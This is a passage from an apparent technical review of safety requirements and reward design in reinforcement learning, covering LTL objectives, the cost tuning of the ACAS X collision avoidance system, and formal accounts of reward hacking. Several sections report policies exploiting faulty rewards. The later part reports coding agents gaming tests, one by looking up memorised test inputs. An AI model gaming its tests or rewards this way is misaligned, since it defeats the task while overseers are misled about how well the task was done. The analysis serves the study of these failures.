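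The machine can be very large. With 100 possible transitions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sets of transitions that it might have to record. If engineers know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, a machine as small as the automaton is enough. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all fully observed, which excludes most robots with cameras.

### Learning without a finite guarantee

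Even a perfect translation doesn't ensure that an algorithm can find the best policy in a known amount of time. The usual standard is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a number of samples engineers can calculate in advance, the policy is close to optimal with high probability. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies the formula.

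They explain the difficulty with two environments. In both, the robot waits in one state and has two actions, each of which usually changes nothing. In the first environment, one action has a small probability p of leading to the goal, and the other has the same probability of leading to a trap. In the second, the actions swap roles. Always choosing the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while always choosing the wrong one never reaches it.

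If p is one in a billion, a robot that makes a million attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of ever leaving the first state, so it will almost certainly have to guess which action is right. More attempts would help for this p, but for any number of attempts there is a smaller p that would almost certainly leave the robot guessing. "Never enter the trap" fails for the same reason.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has 1,000 steps, each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of taking it anywhere, so a wrong guess hardly matters. The delivery vehicle's energy lasts 250 steps, so a guarantee is possible for its requirement to reach the goal in time. The theorem is therefore a reason to write deadlines into requirements, which hazard analysts should often do anyway.

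For requirements without a deadline, researchers have settled for weaker guarantees. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues proposed automaton-based rewards for LTL in 2014, and in 2019 Hahn and colleagues found cases in which the translation was wrong. The corrected versions match the formula only as certain settings approach a limit they can never reach. Le and colleagues' algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, .... With probability 1, it eventually finds an optimal policy, but engineers cannot tell when it has.

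In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) prove a similar guarantee for a much simpler algorithm that learns to reach a goal. The algorithm stores one value and one visit count for each state and action, and never estimates transition probabilities. For 10,000 states and five actions, it stores 100,000 numbers, compared with up to 500 million for earlier methods. The proof covers values stored in a table, not neural networks, and requires that the robot cannot postpone the end of its mission forever, which a limited energy supply ensures.

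### Requirements translated by language models

Goodall and colleagues list rewards with a formal meaning as a way to avoid misspecified rewards and reward hacking. A formula determines which trajectories count as successes, but it can still omit requirements. The robot in Tallinn satisfied the rule "never touch a pedestrian", which is as incomplete in LTL as it is in English.

Language models can now draft rewards or formulas from plain text. When a model revises its rewards after each training run, the result depends on how the trained policies are evaluated. If the evaluation is a success rate that leaves out near misses, the revisions will not correct for them.

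Formulas are easier to check, because each gives a definite answer for any recorded mission. Manganaris and colleagues describe a system by Wu and colleagues that turns instructions into LTL and then into automata. It uses a vote based on which candidate translations are equivalent, and then restricts the robot to plans that the chosen automaton accepts. Voting can remove occasional slips, but it can't remove a misreading that most of the candidates share. "Return to charge whenever the battery is low" could become any of these:

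- G (low → F charge): charge at some point, perhaps after the delivery.
- G (low → (¬goal U charge)): charge before reaching the goal.
- G (low → X charge): be at the charger one step later, which is usually impossible.

An engineer can tell the formulas apart by checking each one against a few missions that a person has already marked as acceptable or not. If the robot delivers its parcel on a low battery and then charges, the mission satisfies only the first formula.

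Error rates per sentence, like error rates per picture, need careful interpretation. If a model translated 95 per cent of requirements correctly and its errors were independent, it would translate all 20 requirements in a list correctly only 36 per cent of the time. The rate also doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones, such as a wrong formula about the battery from a wrong formula about pedestrians.

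## Tuning rewards until safety targets are met: aircraft collision avoidance

The developers of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, adjusted their costs by trial and error, as did the designers of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed. But the ACAS X developers measured each version against numerical targets separate from the costs, and they published many of the details, including what went wrong in early versions.

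ACAS X's developers wrote a probabilistic model of two aircraft in an encounter and used dynamic programming to calculate the best policy from it, whereas most of the controllers described so far learn by trial and error. This makes the effect of the costs easier to study. Apart from approximation errors, the policy is the best one for the model and costs, so if it behaves badly, the developers can look for the cause in those rather than in poor training.

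### The system that ACAS X replaces

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the United States made compulsory after mid-air collisions in 1978 and 1986. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision seems imminent, it issues an alert with an instruction such as to climb, descend or level off. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite an estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply.

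TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. Kochenderfer (2010) reported that these included "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The rules are also hard to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) reported in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that a version with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. They added that more than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts came during normal operations, such as when two aircraft passed with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet.

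### The risk ratio

Actual collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference. In the simulations by Holland and colleagues, the ratio for TCAS was 3.60 per cent, so there were about 36 near collisions with TCAS for every 1,000 without it. The 36 include near collisions that the system causes, for example by telling a pilot to climb into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely above.

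A system could achieve a low risk ratio by alerting so often that pilots stop trusting it. The developers therefore also measured how often the system alerted, how often it told pilots to climb or descend when a gentler instruction would do, and how often it reversed an instruction. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. As with the French railway rule, comparing the new system with an existing one meant they didn't have to choose an acceptable number of collisions.

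### From costs to a policy

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe an encounter with five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until a possible near collision, and the current instruction and the pilot's response to it. Dividing these into steps gives about 15 million states. The main costs are:

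| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Strengthening an instruction, such as from "climb" to "climb faster" | 0.009 |
| Reversing an instruction | 0.008 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.0025 |

The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each state s, it finds the lowest expected future cost:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

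Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and J(s′) is the already calculated expected cost from the next state. Suppose waiting another second has an expected future cost of 0.010, while telling the pilot to climb now has an expected future cost of 0.002, plus 0.0025 for the alert. The total for climbing is 0.0045, so the system alerts. If the expected future costs were 0.003 for waiting and 0.001 for climbing, the alert would raise the total for climbing to 0.0035, and the system would wait.

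Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that the whole calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The aircraft carries the results as a lookup table and consults it once per second. Because the aircraft's sensors are imperfect, the system averages the costs over all possible states, weighted by probability. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the other aircraft will pass safely and a 40 per cent chance that it won't, the average includes both, whereas a system that used only the most likely state would ignore the danger.

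Engineers could instead have the system alert whenever the probability of a near collision exceeds a threshold, as many earlier methods did (Kochenderfer, 2011). Such a threshold accounts for the danger but not for whether an alert would help. In a simplified example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so the best policy does not alert in the last five seconds, however likely a collision is. The best policy also waits when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still far apart, because it will soon be clearer which should pass above the other.

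Like the penalties discussed earlier, the costs don't show what the risk ratio will be, so the developers had to simulate each version to find out. With an alert cost of 0.0025, and ignoring the smaller costs, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014), a set of slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses an example cost of 0.01, which raises that threshold to one percentage point.

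### The tuning loop

Holland and colleagues describe the process as a loop:

1. Choose the costs.
2. Calculate the lookup table.
3. Simulate millions of encounters with ACAS X and with TCAS.
4. Compare the two on every measure and list where ACAS X falls short.
5. Change the costs responsible, or add a new one, and start again.

The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. The US model is based on nine months of radar data. Katz and colleagues explain that such models often have two parts, one that samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds and one that samples their movements from second to second. Each part preserves relationships found in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

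The developers also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, and used separate models for procedures such as approaches to parallel runways. They examined hundreds of encounters by hand. Once they identified a type of bad behaviour, they could write a test for it and run it on all the encounters.

### Nine versions in fifteen months

The first three versions of ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but more often told pilots to climb or descend. The developers raised the penalty for alerts and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the speed the instruction called for. For an aircraft flying level, "level off" then carried a smaller penalty than "climb". By the ninth version, ACAS X issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

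Reversals were a bigger problem. The first version had nearly five times as many as TCAS, and in one encounter it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds without preventing the near collision. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which made that part of the requirement a strict rule. The ninth version had about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

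ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48 per cent, 59 per cent lower than that of TCAS. It caused more than half of the near collisions that remained, but it caused half as many as TCAS did.

The fall in alerts is less certain. Holland and colleagues give it as 59 per cent in their abstract and summary table but 50 per cent in the text. Both figures appear to describe the total number of alerts in the recorded encounters, and they don't explain the difference. The comparison also favours ACAS X, because the recordings include only encounters in which TCAS alerted and omit any in which only ACAS X would have. Asmar and Kochenderfer avoided this problem by using an encounter model, and found 47 per cent fewer alerts when both aircraft had ACAS X. Castle's slides show a smaller reduction for the 2013 flight test version, which alerted in 30 per cent fewer encounters than TCAS. The reduction was apparently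 smaller because the comparison included parallel approaches, military aircraft and formation flights.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its instructions 6 per cent more often, so it did not strictly meet the requirement to match TCAS on everything. Holland and colleagues accepted this because ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that should be safe and strengthens it only if necessary. TCAS often starts with a stronger instruction and then weakens it, which it did more than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

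### What the tuning relied on

The developers could change any penalty without changing the definition of success. The risk ratio is based on the number of near collisions, so raising the penalty for an alert can't improve it unless the aircraft stay further apart. Festor and colleagues had no such independent measure for their dosing policy.

Comparison with TCAS also gave the developers targets they knew were achievable, because TCAS already met them with the same sensors and the same kinds of instructions. For a new kind of machine, such as a delivery robot, there may be no comparable system, so engineers may not know whether the machine missed a target because the reward was poor or because the target was impossible to meet.

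All these measurements depend on the simulations, and the policy depends on the simpler model used to calculate it. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues counted 10,363 alerts from the policy on approaches to parallel runways, compared with 7,580 from TCAS. They had left these approaches out of the model because the aircraft fly close together but are in little danger unless someone makes a mistake. The developers later gave these approaches their own lookup table.

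Asmar and Kochenderfer found that ACAS X was also sensitive to slow pilots. Its lookup table is based on pilots taking an average of five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three for later ones. When one of the two pilots took seven and five seconds instead, the risk ratio more than doubled for ACAS X but rose by only about a third for TCAS. ACAS X was still safer than TCAS, but optimising its policy had made it more dependent on the assumed response times.

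### Requirements outside the optimisation

The costs in the model can depend only on the current state and action. A rule about how long ago an alert ended would need another state variable, and a variable with ten possible values would make the lookup table ten times as large. The developers handled such rules with "online costs", which the aircraft adds to the values from the table during flight. An infinite online cost bans an action, which is how ACAS X is kept from issuing instructions below about 1,000 feet or in the first three seconds after it starts tracking an aircraft.

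Coordination between aircraft also takes place outside the optimisation. The lookup table assumes that the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system. If both have one, they might both tell their pilots to climb. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated 500,000 encounters between equipped aircraft, adding the rules one step at a time:

| System | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 4.92% |
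| With one aircraft forced to give way if the instructions conflict | 1.07% |
| With the first instruction also forced to fit the other aircraft's | 0.59% |
| With all online costs | 0.33% |
| TCAS | 0.88% |

Without coordination, the optimised policy was more than five times as risky as TCAS. Its advantage in these encounters therefore depended on hand-written rules.

Adding rules afterwards can cause new problems because the original calculation didn't include them. Sometimes coordination required an aircraft to reverse its instruction, but ending the alert had a lower expected cost, so ACAS X signalled to the pilots that the conflict was over when it wasn't. The developers fixed this by preventing the system from ending an alert when coordination required a reversal.

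### Automating the search

Choosing costs by hand is slow, but automating the search is difficult too. Lepird (2015) explains in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* that performance depends on the costs in a complicated way, so a method that only makes small improvements can get stuck at a poor setting. Testing one setting took about 20 minutes on 512 computers. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings, would need about 70 days to test 50 generations of 100 settings each.

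The developers instead used a surrogate model, a statistical model that quickly estimates how each setting would perform. The search fits this model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to simulate. Castle describes cycles of about 20 minutes, with analysts pausing the search each week to review the best results and update the objective.

An automated search needs a single score, so someone has to decide how many extra alerts are acceptable to prevent one near collision. Lepird showed aviation experts pairs of designs, asked which they preferred, and inferred the score's weights from their answers. Experts can judge measured results more easily than penalties. A pilot can compare two systems by how often they alert and reverse, but few people could say whether the penalty for a reversal should be 0.008 or 0.009.

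### A version that learns

*Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of search to a policy that does learn by trial and error, for unmanned aircraft that can turn as well as climb or descend. A single lookup table for all these manoeuvres would take up terabytes. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, therefore uses separate tables for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres, whereas a neural network can choose both together.

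Cone and colleagues took their targets from the performance of ACAS Xu: the probabilities of a near collision, an alert and a reversal. They fixed the reward for a near collision at −1 and searched for three other penalties between −1 and 0. Fixing one value loses little, because doubling all the rewards would leave the best policy unchanged. They scored each result M against its target with

S = ½ (M / target)² − ½

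which is 0 when the policy exactly meets the target. Doing twice as badly as the target adds 1.5, while even a perfect result subtracts only 0.5, so a policy gains little by doing very well on one measure and badly on another. The total score gave a weight of 0.80 to alerts, 0.15 to reversals and only 0.05 to near collisions. Cone and colleagues chose these weights because many of the trained policies avoided collisions by alerting almost all the time.

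The three penalties were for alerts, reversals and ending an alert. Without the last, a policy could switch from "climb" to "descend" and avoid the reversal penalty by ending the alert for one step and then starting a new one in the other direction.

The search tried 147 settings, some of them chosen by hand. These are the final results on 50,000 encounters, half of which would have ended in a near collision if the aircraft had not reacted:

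| Policy | Near collision | Alert | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, original penalties | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Learned, tuned penalties | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu (the target) | 0.098% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced near collisions by 61 per cent and reversals by 75 per cent, but the policy still missed all three targets. It had more than twice as many near collisions as ACAS Xu.

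The fall in reversals may also partly reflect how they are counted. The tuned penalties were 0.087 for a reversal and 0.013 for ending an alert. The controller can avoid a reversal by ending the alert and then issuing one in the opposite direction. Every alert has to end eventually, so this adds only one more ending. The added penalty is therefore 0.074 lower than for a reversal, which makes this worthwhile unless the delay raises the probability of a near collision by more than about 7 percentage points. Both penalties were originally 0.05, so there was almost no advantage. If the reversal count, like the penalty, covers only direct switches, the search could have improved its score by making this workaround more attractive. Asmar and Kochenderfer count restarted alerts separately, which would reveal this.

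Learning also made it harder to judge the penalties. Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each set of penalties and kept the best, because identical penalties could produce very different policies. With one set, the three networks alerted in 19, 32 and 92 per cent of encounters. A bad result from dynamic programming suggests a problem with the penalties or the model, but a bad result from a trained network could also come from an unlucky training run.

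### Regulatory acceptance

RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). That paper describes a way to search for likely failures in the finished system. When Katz and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2025, a standard for the large-aircraft version had been published and the FAA had issued instructions for manufacturers. TCAS was still compulsory, so the two systems had to work together.

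Acceptance required flight tests as well as simulations. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to check and update their simulation tools. Pilots then flew with ACAS X across the United States for nine months. These flights showed a need to change the system for tracking other aircraft and the warnings that precede an instruction. Other organisations often evaluate such systems independently before the standards bodies approve them.

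Katz and colleagues consider the move from written rules to a table of optimised costs a significant step for regulators. They expect neural networks to need new certification processes, and they say that deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance is often brittle and needs careful tuning.

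## How a policy can satisfy its reward and miss the requirement

A collision avoidance policy can avoid most of the penalty for a reversal by ending an alert and starting a new one in the opposite direction, but the pilots still get contradictory instructions. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward while defeating its purpose. It depends on a specification gap, a difference between the safety requirement and what the reward or constraint encodes. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

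### Where the gaps enter

A policy can miss a requirement that nobody wrote into the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to adjust social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The reward covered public health and the economy but not the political cost of the rules. Larger policies learned to tighten the rules early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. A real government might struggle to impose strict rules while the public sees no sign of an outbreak.

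A gap between reward and requirement can also arise when engineers reward something easier to measure than what they care about. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, a policy controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The aim was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Suppose 19 cars are doing 30 metres per second on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If letting it in slows all 20 cars to 27, the average falls from 28.5 to 27. Leaving the car on the slip road therefore earns more reward, and the larger policies did this. In the delivery vehicle example, the average number of unsafe steps similarly replaced a limit that applied to every mission.

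A reward can include the right terms but weight them wrongly. In another version of the traffic task, the reward penalized lane changes too lightly, and larger policies did worse on the true objective. The published driving rewards that give a crash a higher score than staying parked have the same kind of fault.

A simulator can leave out the hazard. The delivery robot's simulated buses, for example, always brake in time. Pan and colleagues found a related problem in Riverraid, a video game in which a plane flies over a river full of enemies. They rewarded policies for keeping the plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, and so collected the survival reward without flying the mission.

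A policy can also learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. Suppose the delivery robot loses points whenever it crosses on red, and the simulated pedestrians always obey the lights. A robot that watches the lights and a robot that follows the pedestrians earn the same return, so training favours neither. On a real street, the robot that follows pedestrians will follow the first person who crosses on red. The reward would have penalised that crossing, but the situation never arose in training.

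Engineers need to know which kind of gap they have because each kind needs a different fix. Doubling a penalty helps if its weight was too low, but does nothing if the simulator never produces the penalized event. Training with more varied pedestrians would distinguish the two robots, but would not add a political harm that the reward omits.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with a true reward, which expresses what people want. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy return of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected true return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

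J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can never raise its proxy score in a way that lowers the owner's total. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

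Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that pays 1 point for each room is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy pays more for the attic and bedroom together (2 points) than for the kitchen (1 point), but the owner values the kitchen more (3 points to 2.5).

The robot's choices in these examples are deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each state, and small changes to a policy can raise any of these frequencies while lowering others.

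In the example of the delivery robot with two routes, a crash penalty of 50 gives the short route a return of 9 points, the long route 7.95 and staying at the depot 0. With a penalty of 100, the returns are 8, 7.9 and 0, so the order is the same. If the robot takes the short route on 95 per cent of missions and stays at the depot on the rest, its average return is 8.55 points at a penalty of 50, which is better than the long route, but 7.6 at a penalty of 100, which is worse. The two rewards are therefore a hackable pair, even though they rank the three fixed choices in the same order.

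Considering only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. If the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This proxy need not be a simplification, which Skalse and colleagues define as a reward that ranks some policies as equal but never reverses or adds a preference.

The theorem rules out a general proof that dropping a minor term from a reward is harmless, but it does not imply that training will exploit the omission. The definition counts every pair of policies that the rewards rank differently, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find them, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. It also assumes that the true objective is a reward for states and actions, and a limit on crash risk is not such a reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend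 using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why a policy's true return can rise and then fall during training on a proxy reward.

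A policy's occupancy measure η records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is η · R, the sum of each frequency times its reward, so a reward corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a flat-sided solid in this space, with deterministic policies at its corners. Training moves the policy's frequencies roughly in the direction of the proxy reward until they reach a side of the solid, and then they move along that side.

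An example with two variables is enough to show the effect. Let x be how reliably a robot gives way to pedestrians and y be how quickly it delivers. The operator values 2x + y, but the reward is a proxy, x + 2y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 3.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
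| End | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The proxy and the true reward point in similar directions, about 37 degrees apart, so both returns rise at first. At the limit of what it can achieve, the robot can raise its proxy return only by giving way less often to gain speed, and the true return falls.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards and found them in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't indicate how often rewards written by engineers will fail. They also derived a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training should stop once

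(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × |R₁|

where |R₁| is the length of the proxy reward as a vector. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 2.24, or about 1.34. The proxy return rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to the limit and by 0.71 along it, so the rule stops training at the limit, where the true return is highest.

The early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it has to stop early enough for every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. Engineers also need to know θ. The guarantee no longer applies if they underestimate it, and they have little basis for estimating the effect of a requirement that nobody thought of.

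### Abrupt losses in larger networks

The epidemic, traffic and Riverraid examples come from a wider experiment in which Pan and colleagues studied whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained neural networks of different sizes on each, and scored the results with a true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

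| Task | Fault in the proxy | True return fell in larger networks | Abrupt fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
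| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of game score | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The abrupt falls in true return are the most worrying result for testing. Smaller networks let the waiting car join the motorway, but networks above a certain size stopped it altogether. An engineer who tested only the smaller ones would have had little warning of this. Proxy and true returns were also positively correlated in most of the cases where the true return fell, so a positive correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

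Training length mattered as well as network size. Riverraid policies trained with too little weight on smooth movement did not get worse as networks grew, but their true return fell with longer training.

The blood glucose result is harder to count as a failure. The policy gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The "true" reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. A safety engineer might well prefer the larger network anyway because it lowers the risk to the patient.

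Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on control tasks with much stronger agents. Later evidence is mixed and comes mainly from language models that write software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but none closed it. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

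Stronger models did better in this study, which does not necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A model can also have a gap without exploiting the tests, if it tries but fails to make its features work together, and weaker models presumably fail this way more often. Some agents did exploit the tests, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is closer to Pan and colleagues' findings, reporting that in one environment, hacking appeared only in language models above a certain size.

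### Thirty experts and four numbers

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to write a reward and choose an algorithm. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. The goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger.

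The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 point for every step without hunger would have been enough, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

Sixteen of the 30 final rewards were invalid, meaning that even a policy optimal for the reward performed worse at the real task in some layouts. The share of valid rewards fell from 83 per cent when the food and water were in neighbouring corners to 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

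One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water, because the agent can collect 0.3 points per step by drinking forever, while a trip to the food risks steps at −1. The reward does look sensible as a ranking of how good each state is. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked states in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

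They also looked for overfitting, where a reward works with one learning algorithm but not with others. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, and tested all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. Fifteen participants (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that, with at least one algorithm, produced at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes than the one they submitted. That threshold is 4 steps per episode, so some of the 15 may have lost little. Others lost almost all of these steps. With one algorithm, one participant's rejected reward produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode, and the submitted one produced 0.2.

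In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking of the rewards was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12). An engineer who changes these settings therefore can't assume that a carefully tuned reward will still work. The study covers a single toy task, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, but in real control tasks an engineer has far more than four numbers to set correctly.

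Follow-up work gave designers a score for how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. In the same toy task, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) found that the score made 11 users 41 per cent more successful at selecting rewards that produced good policies. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that it also helped with landing a simulated spacecraft, but participants still revised their designs 40 times.

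### Treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the invalid rewards worked in the easiest layout and failed in others. This pattern supports inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. As Booth and colleagues describe it, the method treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal and infers what the true reward might be. If the delivery robot's designers never thought about standing bus passengers, the lack of a penalty for making a bus brake is weak evidence about whether they would mind. An algorithm can then consider several possible rewards and choose cautiously where they differ.

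The method assumes that the written reward already leads to near-optimal behaviour, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. This assumption was false for 17 per cent of the participants in the grid experiment, even in the easiest layout.

Another option is to learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The usual model of these choices is

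P(a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)))

where r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. A difference of 2 points means that the person chooses the better trajectory about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward until it predicts the recorded choices.

A learned reward is still a proxy. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on the data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, because optimisation leads the policy to situations that the data hardly cover. The same change of distribution makes error rates unreliable for controllers that copy an expert.

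Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the engineer's reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy, which need not be very good. When the written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, their method tends to lower the reward of the worse one rather than raise that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. On a set of tasks from Pan and colleagues, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

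The judge in those experiments was a simulation that drew its answers from the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice the same faults. Accidents may also be too rare to appear in the recordings that people judge. If a robot hits 0.4 pedestrians per million crossings, 10,000 pairs of recorded crossings have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing a collision, so engineers would have to stage dangerous crossings for people to judge.

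### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy that people already consider acceptable, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

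Average speed is a reasonable proxy by this definition, since faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. This correlation no longer holds when the policy parks cars on the slip road, which human drivers rarely do.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true return improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

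χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

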